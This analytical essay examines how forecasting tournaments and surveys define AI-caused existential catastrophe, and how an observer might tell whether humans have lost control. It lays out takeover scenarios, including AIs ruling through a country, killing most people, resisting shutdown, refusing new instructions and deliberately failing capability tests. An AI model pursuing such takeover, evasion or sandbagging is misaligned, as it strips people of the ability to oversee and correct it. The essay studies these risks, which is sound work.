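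Most of the apparent convergence, on a ratio scale, comes from widening the outcome. The longer period does the rest, and it reverses the direction of the disagreement after 2100. The median sceptic gave a 12% chance of one of the bad outcomes between 2100 and 2200, and 20% between 2200 and 3023. The concerned medians were 3% and 1%. (The sceptics' three periods add up to about 40%, more than their 30% for the whole thousand years, because medians of separate answers need not add up.)

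The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about what AI will do, despite the similar totals of 40% and 30%. For the period before 2100, the concerned group gave its highest probability, 12%, to an AI intentionally causing extinction, which the sceptics put at about 0.02%. The sceptics gave their highest, 4%, to people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state. A dictator who used an obedient AI in this way would count towards the total, even though the AI would not be unaligned.

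### What the numbers let through

The $1 trillion threshold is harder to picture than a number of survivors, and one sceptic changed their forecast as they came to understand the definition better. They started at 0.1%, and at first thought the "million years" ruled out almost everything except extinction. They then raised the forecast to 0.3%, partly because they realised that a disaster before 2100 could count even if the last people died in 2120 or 2220. Later, they worked out that output below $1 trillion would be more than 99% below today's level, which they took to mean the death of at least 85% of humanity and near-total destitution for the rest. They lowered the forecast to 0.2%, again partly for this reason.

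The 85% figure is a guess about how little people can live on. If 15% of eight billion people survived, $1 trillion would give them about $830 per person per year. If people could live on less, more of them could survive. A low output figure also doesn't show what people lack, since villagers who grow their own food may sell almost nothing. Nobody knows how to express the output of the year 500,000 in 2022 dollars.

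It is even harder to decide whose output to count. Suppose that AI systems take over and run an economy a hundred times the size of today's, while people own nothing and decide nothing. If the AI systems' production counts, there has been no collapse. In another question, on economic growth, Rosenberg and colleagues excluded production by AI outside human control. The notes to the collapse test contain no such exclusion. If they did, the takeover would count as a collapse if people controlled less than $1 trillion of production for long enough, even if the AI systems kept everyone in comfort.

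The population threshold has a different weakness. A band of 5,000 survivors whose numbers grew by only 0.1% a year would pass the threshold of 1 million in about 5,300 years. Survivors would stay below it for a million years only if something held their numbers down, such as a ruined environment or a ruler who limited births. An AI that kept people on a reserve for a million years would meet the test if it kept 900,000 of them, but not if it kept 9 million in the same conditions.

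The tournament's limit of 5,000 has no minimum duration, so an adjudicator could apply it as soon as survivors produced a reliable count, without waiting a million years. But it would classify humanity as extinct even if 4,000 survivors went on to rebuild civilisation over the following millennia. Under the million-year rule, that recovery would make the answer no. A very small population is a practical stand-in for extinction because it is good evidence that humanity may die out, but recovery is not known to be impossible below either 5,000 or 1 million people.

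### Who counts as human

A headcount also needs a rule about whom to count. In the 2023 study, a biological creature counts as human if it meets at least one of three conditions: it descends from the humans of 2022 through an unbroken chain of live births, it could mate with a human of 2022 and produce viable offspring, or at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 randomly selected biology professors from 2022 would identify it as *Homo*.

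People with edited genes would count as human because of their ancestry, no matter how extensive the edits. A baby from an artificial womb might not have had a "live birth", but would count if it could have children with a human of 2022. None of the conditions mentions a place, so settlers on Mars would count too. The tournament's extinction question referred to the *global* population, which could cause a dispute if 6,000 people lived on Mars and none on Earth.

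The ancestry condition would count the survivors' descendants as human even if, over a million years, they evolved into small-brained animals without language, so humanity would not be extinct. Greaves thinks human extinction is worse than that of other species partly because our intelligence gave us the technology to live better and perhaps to settle other worlds, an ability these animals would have lost. The $1 trillion threshold would probably cover this case instead, since the animals would have no economy, but only if output had fallen below it before 2100.

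Frozen embryos raise another problem. Suppose an AI kills everyone but keeps a vault of embryos, then thaws some a thousand years later and raises the children. An observer during those thousand years would probably say that humanity was extinct, because a frozen embryo does not seem to be a creature that could mate with anyone. But the children would count as human, and the definition does not settle whether humanity had gone extinct and come back or had never fully died out.

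The researchers added an exception for uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer. If all humans *choose* to become digital entities, that does not count as an existential catastrophe, even though no biological humans remain. A panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, would decide unclear cases.

The panel would have trouble applying this exception. An AI might persuade people to upload by lying about what would happen to them, and the panel would have to decide whether they had really chosen it. The word "all" would also cause trouble. If nearly everyone uploaded willingly but 500,000 people stayed behind, and their descendants remained that few for a million years, the population would meet the collapse test. The exception, read literally, would not apply, even though everyone had got what they wanted. The panel would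 also have to decide whether the digital entities had experiences at all, a question that a rule based on counting bodies was supposed to avoid.

### Why the Institute left out dystopia

The Institute's researchers first wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition, which includes a future where civilisation survives in a terrible form. They interviewed experts and exchanged drafts, but couldn't find resolution criteria that satisfied them for an "unrecoverable dystopia", and had even more trouble with the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Their advisers from the concerned side thought that extinction and unrecoverable collapse would cover enough of what mattered, so the researchers kept those two.

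The concerned group still gave a median of 20% under the narrower definition, which supports the advisers' view. But that definition could leave out AI takeovers that people survive, and this affected one participant's forecast. This person began at 65%, the highest forecast in the study, and came down to 55% after giving more weight to scenarios in which AI takes over but people do not immediately die out, including one in which the AI preserves humans so that it can trade with distant aliens. The participant tentatively put the chance of a takeover without extinction at 10%. The forecast of an existential catastrophe fell because the participant had moved some probability to this outcome, and someone who saw only the two numbers might have mistaken the drop for greater optimism about keeping control of AI.

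The AI Impacts survey asked about permanent and severe disempowerment, but respondents can disagree about how much power people must lose for it to count as severe.

The Institute tried a numerical substitute for dystopia in its survey of the wider set of outcomes. It used the method of the *World Happiness Report*, which ranks countries by how people rate their own lives from 0 to 10. Well-being was low enough to count if the median country scored below 4. In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, with 5.684. The population also had to be at least half its 2023 level, which kept these outcomes separate from mass death.

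This test would be much easier to check than lost potential, provided that somebody still ran honest surveys. But a dictator could frighten people into giving high scores. A world government might abolish separate countries, leaving no median across countries to calculate. Because each country counts once, misery in a few very large countries might hardly affect the result. The test also has no minimum duration, so a bad decade could count as much as a permanent tyranny.

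Even with perfect surveys, people living comfortably under AI rule might rate their lives at 8 out of 10. When a reader pressed the researchers on such takeovers, they said they wanted better questions for future projects and that the main thing to define was AI control of resources and power.

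## How could an observer tell that surviving humans have lost control?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned the Forecasting Research Institute about AI takeovers that people survive. He thought its 2023 definition of existential catastrophe, extinction or a million-year collapse, covered only about a quarter of the existential risk he expected from AI takeover. He expected the economy to grow enormously when AI systems took power, and he expected them to keep some humans alive. If he is right, a forecaster who felt certain that AI takeover would cause an existential catastrophe should answer the Institute's question with about 25%.

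### Takeovers that people survive

Greenblatt gave five scenarios that the 2023 definition would miss. In one violent scenario, AI systems that nobody effectively controls seize the world and kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, but many others survive. The AIs keep nearly all resources and give the survivors a tiny share, perhaps a billionth or a trillionth, out of slight kindness or in the hope of a favour from distant civilisations. Even that share could support an enormous population of digital people, if the survivors wanted one.

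In another scenario, AIs gain control of an AI company, form a partnership with a powerful country and become that country's real rulers. They trade and negotiate with other countries. Killing large numbers of people never helps them, because at first it would offend human allies they still need, and later they are so strong that they have no need to do it.

In a more peaceful scenario, AIs bargain for legal rights and then grow rich by working. They respect people's clearest property rights but not, for example, humanity's claim to outer space, and they eventually acquire most of the world's power and resources. In a nastier scenario, AIs want something from living humans, perhaps an audience to gloat over, and force them to do things they never agreed to. In the last scenario, AIs kill almost everyone, leaving fewer than a million people alive. They freeze some others and preserve the means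 to recreate a human population, and later they give humanity a moderate amount of resources.

| Scenario | Do more than 10% die within five years? | Extinction or million-year collapse? | What official statistics might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent takeover with survivors | Yes, if the dead exceed about 800 million | No | Far fewer people, high output |
| Takeover through a country | No | No | One unusually successful country |
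| AIs that grow rich legally | No | No | AIs as the main owners of property |
| People kept for a purpose | Not necessarily | No | People alive, perhaps in good health |
| Near-extermination, then recovery | Yes | No | A population that crashed and came back |

If fewer than 5,000 people were left at its lowest point, the last scenario would count as extinction under the rule in the Institute's 2022 tournament, even though humans came back.

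Greenblatt accepts that people may disagree about how bad it would be for AI to take over through a country or to get rich legally, since everyone alive at the time might live a full and comfortable life. He counts both as existential catastrophes because humanity would lose most of what it could have done in the long run.

Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI separates the question of whether humans lose power from the question of whether that loss is a catastrophe. One premise is that misaligned AI systems together gain enough power to permanently disempower roughly all of humanity. Carlsmith put this at 40%, assuming the earlier steps of his argument. A further premise, which he put at 95%, is that the disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks the AIs would use the universe well can reject the further premise and still agree that humans have lost power.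 An observable test needs that agreement, but the premise about power includes no rule for recognising the loss.

Greenblatt also estimates that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time, and puts the chance that it leads to literal extinction within 300 years at about 25%. The "half" is an average over very different outcomes. If extinction contributes 25 of the 50 percentage points, then about a third of people die on average in the other three-quarters of takeovers. Many of those takeovers could kill no one if a few killed nearly everyone. An observer could therefore learn little from a death count about whether a takeover had happened.

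These are Greenblatt's own guesses about what AI systems would want, and he noted that the concerned group in the 2023 study seemed to disagree with him.

### The displacement question

Josh Rosenberg, who led the 2023 study, replied that the Institute needed these details for future questions. The study had already included one question about takeover, because some participants and early readers said they feared this outcome most. Rosenberg and colleagues asked people in what year, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and had at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

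A gap of 405 years must reflect some real disagreement about AI. But the forecasters were asked when they would *agree* with a statement, so each of them decides whether it has come true. Two people could watch the same events and agree in different decades without either making a mistake.

The comparison with other species is also imprecise, because humans control some species much more than others. A farmer decides when a chicken is born, what it eats and when it dies. Humans have much less control over rats, which still live in large cities despite centuries of effort to get rid of them. A forecaster who thinks of chickens should give a later date than one who thinks of rats, because AI would need more power over humans to satisfy the statement.

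Rosenberg also called the question "highly imperfect" because it can count a world where people choose to defer to AI advisers. Suppose that in 2060 elected parliaments follow AI advice on almost everything, because doing so has turned out well for thirty years. Twice a year they reject the advice, and the AI systems carry out the parliaments' plan instead. AI influences most of what happens, but people can end the arrangement whenever they like. Someone who takes power to mean influence over outcomes might agree with the statement, while someone who takes it to mean the ability to overrule others would not. Rosenberg added that the question was ambiguous if humans and AI merged.

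### Has the Institute found a better question?

Besides his scenarios, Greenblatt had suggested asking about extreme AI capabilities and energy use, which Rosenberg thought useful but not directly about takeover.

A later pilot did include energy use. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Institute to ask eight experts and ten superforecasters for the chances of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. METR chose the events as signs of very rapid growth or instability. These events would be poor signs of a takeover, because energy use could double if people ordered a vast number of data centres and robots, and could rise slowly while AIs took over a country from within.

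The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent surveys still define their largest AI disaster by deaths. In May and June 2026, it asked its standing panel about an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also forecasts whether democracies will become authoritarian, as measured by the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two more of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040. This question is mostly about which humans hold power. A country's score would fall if a dictator used obedient AI to arrest opponents, but it might stay good if elections were free and legislators no longer understood the bills that AI systems wrote for them.

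A survey a few weeks earlier asked whether AI would make people better or worse at difficult decisions, and 58% of experts expected an improvement, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. People could become better at making decisions and still have fewer to make. The published highlights of these two surveys include no question about AI takeover. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of forecasts made by language models and compares them with the expert panel's estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Those estimates are also for the disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

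An older project came closer to a test of control. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, about events that would change their estimates of extinction from AI. One expert described AI locking many people out of control over their own lives in some area of administration, with an inadequate response. The researchers turned this into a question that resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in any one country do at least one of the following:

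- keep 1% of the population from all or a substantial part of their money for a year, or keep domestic owners from assets worth 0.5% of GDP for as long;
- stop 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election;
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months;
- restrict more than 10% of the population's access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for three months;
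- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year.

For scale, the researchers note that about 2.5% of voting-age Americans cannot vote because of a criminal conviction, which is about half the voting threshold.

Courts, banks and electoral offices keep records that could settle most of these points. But the rule counts exclusions regardless of who wanted them. Suppose mobile networks install an AI filter to keep children off adult websites that are legal in that country. If children make up more than 10% of the population, the answer becomes yes after three months, even though parents asked for the filter and can have it removed. The rule also drops the expert's condition about an inadequate response, so a country could repair the damage, ban the system and still count.

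The rule can also miss a takeover, because AIs that ruled through a national government might have no reason to freeze a bank account or turn anyone away from a polling station. McCaslin and colleagues intended the question as an early sign of extinction, not as a way to settle whether humanity had lost control. Based on eight forecasters' answers, it was the second most informative of the 23 questions compared. The work ended in October 2023, before Greenblatt and Rosenberg's exchange.

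### Power that nobody uses

Greenblatt suggested testing whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture people if they chose to. Rosenberg thought this was heading in a helpful direction. An advantage of this test is that the answer can be yes even if nobody dies and the AIs are kind, so it can cover comfortable worlds as well as cruel ones.

This test gives the wrong answer if people control very dangerous AI systems. In most democracies, the army could overthrow the government if enough soldiers wanted to. People still say that the government controls the army, because soldiers obey its orders and officers who refuse can lose their posts. Suppose that in 2050 robots do all the fighting, and that they have followed every lawful order for twenty years, including orders to stand down. They could still easily kill people if they wanted to. Greenblatt's wording doesn't count this as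 a takeover, but only because it refers to AIs that are already "in control", which is what the observer is trying to find out.

The test could also miss a real loss of control. Suppose people keep a few hidden nuclear weapons that could destroy most of the world's data centres. The AIs could not easily attack them, so the test would show no loss of control. But the AIs might still own nearly everything and settle the rest of the galaxy, while people could do nothing except threaten to destroy the machines that feed them.

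It also matters whether the AIs act as a group. In the scenario where AIs grow rich legally, thousands of rival systems might police one another. The others would stop any system that attacked people, but all of them together could kill everyone. Whether the AIs could easily do so depends on whether they would ever cooperate, and humans might have no way to know that.

Even if it is perfectly worded, the test concerns an ability that may never be used. Engineers can learn how much weight a bridge will bear by loading a similar one until it breaks, but there is only one world, and no one can let AI systems attack it as an experiment. An observer has to infer the ability from smaller tests and from what the systems are connected to.

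Evaluators can also run smaller tests on one model, without waiting for it to escape. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. If a model succeeded in a test of these abilities, that would show it could evade the people trying to switch it off, but not that AI systems could defeat every government, with its armies, power stations and other AI systems. A failure would be weak evidence of safety, because a capable model might recognise the test and fail on purpose.

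### Owning things and deciding what to do with them

Measuring how much AI systems own seems easier than guessing what they could do, because governments already record who owns land, companies and debts. If AIs held 99% of the world's wealth, that would be strong evidence that people had lost influence.

A statistic on AI ownership could miss the takeover through a country, because the factories, land and weapons might still belong to a state with human ministers. AI ownership would then be zero both before and after the takeover. Something similar could happen in private business. People who save for a pension often own shares without voting at shareholder meetings, because a fund manager votes for them. If AI systems ran every fund and chose every company director, humans could own all the shares and still have no say in how companies are run.

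People may still have control even if AIs own most of the economy. Suppose the economy grows to a hundred times its present size and AIs own 99% of it. People's 1% is then worth as much as everything they own today. If a human legislature can still tax the AIs, break up their companies and change their legal rights, people may have more control over the world than they do now. People have lost control if the AIs can ignore the legislature, even though they own the same amount.

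Today's wealth is also a poor guide to who will get resources that nobody has reached yet. AIs might produce only 5% of world output but own every spacecraft that can reach another star. Greenblatt is mainly concerned with resources beyond Earth, which would be worth nothing in current accounts.

An investigator could ask who can sell, redirect or destroy each important asset without anyone else's permission. For a power station, this means checking who holds the passwords, who can enter the control room and whether the staff could run it by hand. The answers are much better evidence of control than a share register. But if the human owners have held the passwords for twenty years without using them, the investigator still doesn't know whether the passwords would work if the owners' instructions conflicted with the AI systems' goals.

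### Trying to take a decision back

Attempts to overrule an AI system leave evidence that other people can check, because someone gives an order on a known date and the system either stops or continues. Sienicki and Sienicki propose that investigators check whether people can challenge a system's decisions, change its objectives or replace it. The most direct way to find out is to attempt these things.

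Some existing forecasting questions come close to testing whether humans have lost control. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy an AI that had cost at least $10 million to develop, after it had sought power. An attempt counts as a yes even if it fails, whereas a test of control would have to record whether it succeeded.

Most successful attempts would prove very little. An AI system that had already escaped human control could let people reverse decisions it didn't care about, such as the route of a bus. Suppose such a reversal succeeds 95% of the time whether or not people are in control. An observer who starts at 50% will still be at 50% after a thousand successes. Now suppose people order the AI systems to hand over half of their computing power, and that this would succeed 95% of the time if people were in control but only 5% if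 they weren't. By Bayes' rule, which combines the starting probability with the evidence, the chance that people are in control after a success is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5} = 0.95$$

One order that the AI systems have reason to resist is therefore a better test of human control than any number of orders they have no reason to resist. The figures are invented, and the 5% would be hard to estimate. A patient system might accept a serious loss in a test because it expected to regain everything later.

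Governments would rarely want to test their control by taking away half of the computing power that runs hospitals, farms and banks, because doing so could kill people even if every machine obeyed. A smaller rehearsal, such as moving one city's water supply to human operators for a week, would be safer. It would show whether the operators still knew how to do the job, but it might not show whether the AI systems would resist a larger test, because they might have no reason to resist a small one.

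A refusal is also hard to interpret because of the harm it causes. If a government switches off its AI systems and reverses the order two days later because food deliveries have stopped, an observer could say that it freely changed its mind or that it never had a real choice. Modern cities would also suffer without electricity, yet few people would say that the power grid governs them. The grid has no goals, whereas an AI system might use people's dependence to get its way. An observer would need evidence that the system had arranged or exploited the shortage.

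People may be able to replace an AI system and still lack control. Each year, a ministry might remove one system and install a near copy on the recommendation of a third, and its records would show a successful replacement every time. Replacement is evidence of control only if people could choose a system with different objectives, or no AI system at all.

An irreversible decision doesn't by itself show that humans have lost control. People who are fully in charge can drive a species to extinction or write a constitutional clause that can't be amended. An investigator should therefore ask whether people can still make the next decision differently, and which people can. If one dictator can replace every AI system but the other eight billion people can't influence the dictator, humans as a species have kept control, though almost no individual human has any.

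### A loss without a date

Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that humanity could lose control without any AI system trying to seize it, through steps that may each look sensible to the person taking them. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI fills those roles better and more cheaply, institutions have less reason to satisfy people. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies can more easily act against voters' wishes, and those companies can use their wealth to push for rules that favour further automation.

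A gradual loss of control is hard to date, which is a serious problem for a resolution criterion with a deadline. In a hypothetical tax office in 2030, an AI system recommends decisions and officials read every one. By 2035, the officials approve 98% without changing them. By 2042, nobody in the office can explain the tax code, and a few years later parliament abolishes the approvals because they cause delay. In 2061, a new government tries to restore human decisions and finds that it can't collect taxes without the system, which won't follow the new instructions. An observer can date the failed attempt to 2061, but people may have lost the ability to restore human decisions twenty years earlier, and if no government had tried, that loss would have no visible date.

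Earlier measures of how much people delegate to AI could help an observer judge whether humans have lost control. McCaslin and colleagues included questions about whether, by 2030, the average large American company will complete 10% of its purchasing without direct human involvement, and whether, by 2050, at least 2% of Americans will strongly agree that they rely on an AI's advice for nearly every important decision in their lives and that the AI knows what is best for them. Both are measurable, but neither would show that humans had lost control, because people can delegate purchasing for decades and still take it back quickly, or rely heavily on advice that they remain able to ignore.

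The 98% approval rate in the tax office is ambiguous in the same way. Officials may have approved nearly everything because the recommendations were good, or because they had stopped reading them. An auditor could slip some deliberately bad recommendations into the queue, much as airports test their security staff with fake weapons. If officials caught none of them, the auditor would know that the human check had become a formality. This would show fairly well when officials had stopped paying attention, but they might be able to start again.

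One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people with trustworthy AI advisers could ask where these changes were leading and vote to stop them while they still could. This reply is strong if each step is reversible and the warning arrives early. It is weaker if each country fears that slowing down will give its rivals an advantage, because everyone might then understand the outcome and still be unable to prevent it. Given this disagreement, an observer would learn more from repeated reversal tests than from a single one. If people could change the AI systems' objectives in 2040 and 2045 but not in 2050, they lost control between 2045 and 2050, provided that the earlier successes were real.

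Another objection is that ordinary people already have little control. A single voter almost never decides a national election, and no institution can make a decision on behalf of humanity. A test therefore needs a baseline. Observers could check whether groups of people can still change a law, dismiss a government or close a company, and compare the results with those from, say, 2025. This would detect a decline even if humanity was never fully in control.

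### What forecasters take disempowerment to mean

Surveys usually leave these choices to the people answering them. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who allowed their answers to be published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. They were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, so the figures can't be taken to represent experts in general. One critic also thought the organisers had invited people partly because those people shared certain views.

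The survey defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each better and more cheaply than human workers. Its question about disempowerment had no comparable definition, and respondents' comments show that they used different ones. One would not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if people like us were no longer around. Another counted only futures in which humanity had lost control *and* few or none of its values survived. A third put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but thought that disempowerment might not make the future bad. A fourth asked how much control most of us have over our time even today.

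These readings can give opposite answers for the same future, even when respondents agree on every fact about who gives orders to whom. Suppose AIs seize power by force in 2070, permanently exclude people from every important decision, and then govern by values that most people would endorse. The respondent who looks at the influence of human preferences could say that this is not disempowerment, and the one who requires both lost control and lost values would also say no. Someone who takes "permanent human disempowerment" literally would say yes.

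Larger surveys have the same problem, and their results also vary with the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Across three versions of the question, the median estimate was 5% for future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, 10% for human inability to control advanced AI causing that outcome, and 5% for AI advances causing it within 100 years.

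The version about inability to control AI describes only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so a consistent person could not give it a higher probability than the general version. Different respondents answered the two versions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, or respondents may have understood "disempowerment" more broadly when the question mentioned control.

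The 10% median in the AI Impacts survey edition published in September 2026 is double a 5% figure from 2023, but this doesn't by itself show that researchers' concern doubled, because in 2023 a change of wording alone was enough to produce the same difference. Only answers to identical questions can be safely compared. Even those answers would combine some people's forecasts about who will hold power with other people's forecasts about whether the AIs in power will have the right values.

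## Can a test say that resources are going to low-value ends?

People who worry that AIs in power will have the wrong values often have in mind how the AIs would use matter and energy. A vastly larger economy could support billions of happy people, or it could make vast numbers of an object that nobody wants. The stakes are largest beyond Earth, because other stars hold far more energy than people have ever used. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the allocation of newly valuable resources in space among the challenges that rapid AI progress would bring, and warns that many of them may not go well by default. If AIs claimed those resources and wasted them, humanity would lose most of what it might have achieved, even if life on Earth carried on as before.

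A population count would not show whether resources are going to low-value ends. Checking whether people or AIs are in control would show this only if AIs always used resources badly and people always used them well. Some definitions of catastrophe therefore refer to how resources are used, which means someone has to decide which uses are wasteful.

### Twenty per cent of the best future

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put a number on this idea for Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* is a market on what the reason for a good outcome will be, if there is one. Its prices are therefore not probabilities of survival, but Yudkowsky had to define "okay". An outcome must meet two conditions:

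- it achieves at least 20% of the maximum "cosmopolitan value" that humanity could have attained;
- existing humans don't suffer death or any other awful fate.

"Cosmopolitan" refers to a standpoint that welcomes minds and ways of life very different from our own. The maximum is what humanity could have attained with superintelligent AI that correctly followed humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. His proposal starts from the wishes of all humans, weighted equally, and relies on where those wishes would converge.

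An adjudicator can't carry out that extrapolation or find out what future it would have produced. If people's wishes would never converge, there may be no single maximum to take 20% of.

The condition about existing humans is easier to check, but Yudkowsky makes an exception to it. One of the listed reasons for success is that today's civilisation collapses before anyone builds powerful AI, and a wiser one replaces it. This would count as okay on Manifold even if many people now alive died. If a nuclear war kills two billion people and the survivors' descendants build a wonderful future, the outcome can count as okay, but it couldn't if an AI killed the same people on the way to an equally wonderful future. The verdict therefore depends partly on how the future came about, even though the criterion is supposed to describe only how good it is.

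Readers mostly objected to the 20%. One of them asked Yudkowsky why 20% was acceptable but 0.00002% was not, since both shares are far more than people can imagine. If a billion galaxies are within reach, 0.00002% of them is 200 galaxies. Yudkowsky replied that the threshold was "arbitrary and personal". He said that, given how bad things looked, he would accept a little over 20%, but would keep looking for something better if the figure were much lower.

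Another reader defended him by arguing that if you discovered your life could have been a million times better, but someone had decided for you that the life you got was good enough, you would probably object, even if you had been happy. A critic thought a better comparison was playing Russian roulette while holding a lottery ticket, where surviving without winning the lottery is an okay outcome. Another critic found it "fairly disingenuous" to warn that AI will very probably be bad for humans if the bad outcomes include human civilisations that span hundreds of galaxies.

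Thresholds for deaths are arbitrary too, but officials can check them by counting the dead. An adjudicator might be unable to tell 2% of cosmopolitan value from 40%, because nobody can measure it.

### From Strong Utopia to Strong Dystopia

Soares and his colleague Rob Bensinger place futures on a scale instead of using a single threshold. They compare each future with a concrete scenario, which is easier to picture than a percentage of value. The scale covers the part of the universe that humanity could in principle reach.

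| Level | How good the future is |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the potential value is achieved |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations |
| Pretty Good | Worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
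| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

The benchmarks help people with similar values explain what they expect, but they don't help an adjudicator much, because somebody still has to judge whether a strange future is better or worse than a universe full of people like us. The size of the reachable universe is also uncertain. Soares and Bensinger define it as ending where the expansion of space makes travel impossible, or at the defended borders of an advanced alien civilisation, and nobody knows where any such borders are.

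It is also unclear where Yudkowsky's 20% falls on this scale. If the best possible future is a hundred times better than one full of glorious but merely human civilisations, then a Weak Utopia could achieve only 1% of the potential value, and so would not be "okay" even though most people would be delighted with it. Soares thinks limiting ourselves to human intelligence would close off a huge fraction of what is possible, so he has to take this case seriously.

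Soares also gave rough odds for a future in which humans never build superintelligence and no aliens interfere. He gave about 14% to a Strong Utopia, 68% to a Weak Utopia, and 15% to futures that are "meh" or worse. He called the numbers unstable and off-the-cuff, but they show that someone who greatly fears unaligned AI thinks humans could also use the universe badly. So finding that resources were going to low-value ends would not show that AI had taken them.

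### Singularia or Paperclipalypse?

Forecasting sites have asked about good and bad futures using much simpler labels. In *Will there be a positive transition* (2020), Metaculus asks whether there will be a positive transition to a world with radically smarter-than-human AI. The question stays open until 2300, and 415 forecasters collectively put the chance at 50.8%, with a spread from 22% to 70%. The other 49.2% might stand for extinction, a comfortable world that wastes the stars' resources, or a future in which nobody builds such an AI. Yudkowsky and his critics would also disagree about what counts as "positive", and could give opposite answers after watching people live happily in 200 galaxies.

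Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) offers more detailed outcomes, to be judged in 2050. The options come from *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak. In *AI-Fizzle*, progress stalls. In *Futurama* and *AI-Dystopia*, AI changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, for better and for worse respectively. In *Singularia* and *Paperclipalypse*, AI systems become something like an alien civilisation that no longer needs human data, hardware or energy. In Singularia they treat people as benevolent gods would and give them unlimited abundance, while in Paperclipalypse they are hostile or indifferent and humanity dies out.

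An adjudicator could tell these two outcomes apart by checking whether anyone was alive, but an AI civilisation could turn out in other ways. AIs could be indifferent to people and still leave them a nature reserve, or be kind to most people and cruel to the rest. A trader on Manifold asked what would happen if there were several gods, some less benevolent than others. A critic of *Five Worlds of AI* objected that each world only represents a larger collection of outcomes, and that the worlds chosen are far apart. Most of the difficult verdicts would concern futures in between.

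Isaac Grosof, who commented on the essay, disagreed with Aaronson and Barak about where to draw the line between Singularia and Paperclipalypse. Grosof doesn't feel especially tied to the human species, and would call a future Singularia if beings of some kind have interesting, fulfilling and joyful lives, and Paperclipalypse if nothing like that ever happens again. If AIs killed every human and then built a joyful civilisation of their own, the original definitions would class this as Paperclipalypse because humans are extinct, but Grosof would call it Singularia.

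The essay concedes that people could look at the same future and disagree about whether it was Futurama or AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked which world covered people becoming cyborgs, Aaronson answered that it depended on whether you consider cyborg life "heaven, hell, or neither".

Two Manifold markets use the same five worlds and run until 2150. The site's moderators will decide the outcome of *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* based on their opinions, and the market's description says that Metaculus' date of 2050 is plausibly too early to judge correctly. The creator of *Which AI future will we get?* plans to decide its outcome personally, using the market's prices as a guide, and admits that it is as much an opinion poll as a prediction market.

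| World | Metaculus, July 2025 | Manifold, moderators decide | Manifold, creator decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |

The two Manifold markets give Singularia and Paperclipalypse similar combined probabilities, 45% and 49%, but one gives Paperclipalypse more than four times the probability that the other does. Both markets are small, and their prices may date from different times. Traders also have little reason to correct a price when they won't collect their winnings until 2150. But some of the gap could come from the wording, because both markets label Paperclipalypse "our extinction or similar", and traders have to guess what a moderator or the creator would count as similar.

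### People who prosper on a millionth of the resources

Suppose AI systems that nobody controls divide up the reachable universe and leave people a millionth of it. That is more than the billionth or trillionth in Greenblatt's violent takeover, and here nobody dies. If a billion galaxies are within reach and each has 100 billion stars, people get a thousand galaxies, or 12,500 stars for each of eight billion people. They are healthy and safe, live as long as they like, and run their own affairs. The AIs use everything else for projects that no human understands.

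An adjudicator would find no catastrophe under the extinction or collapse tests, but probably would under a test for control, since people can't change how the AIs divided the universe. Singularia is the closest of Aaronson and Barak's worlds to this scenario, because people have more than they could ever use.

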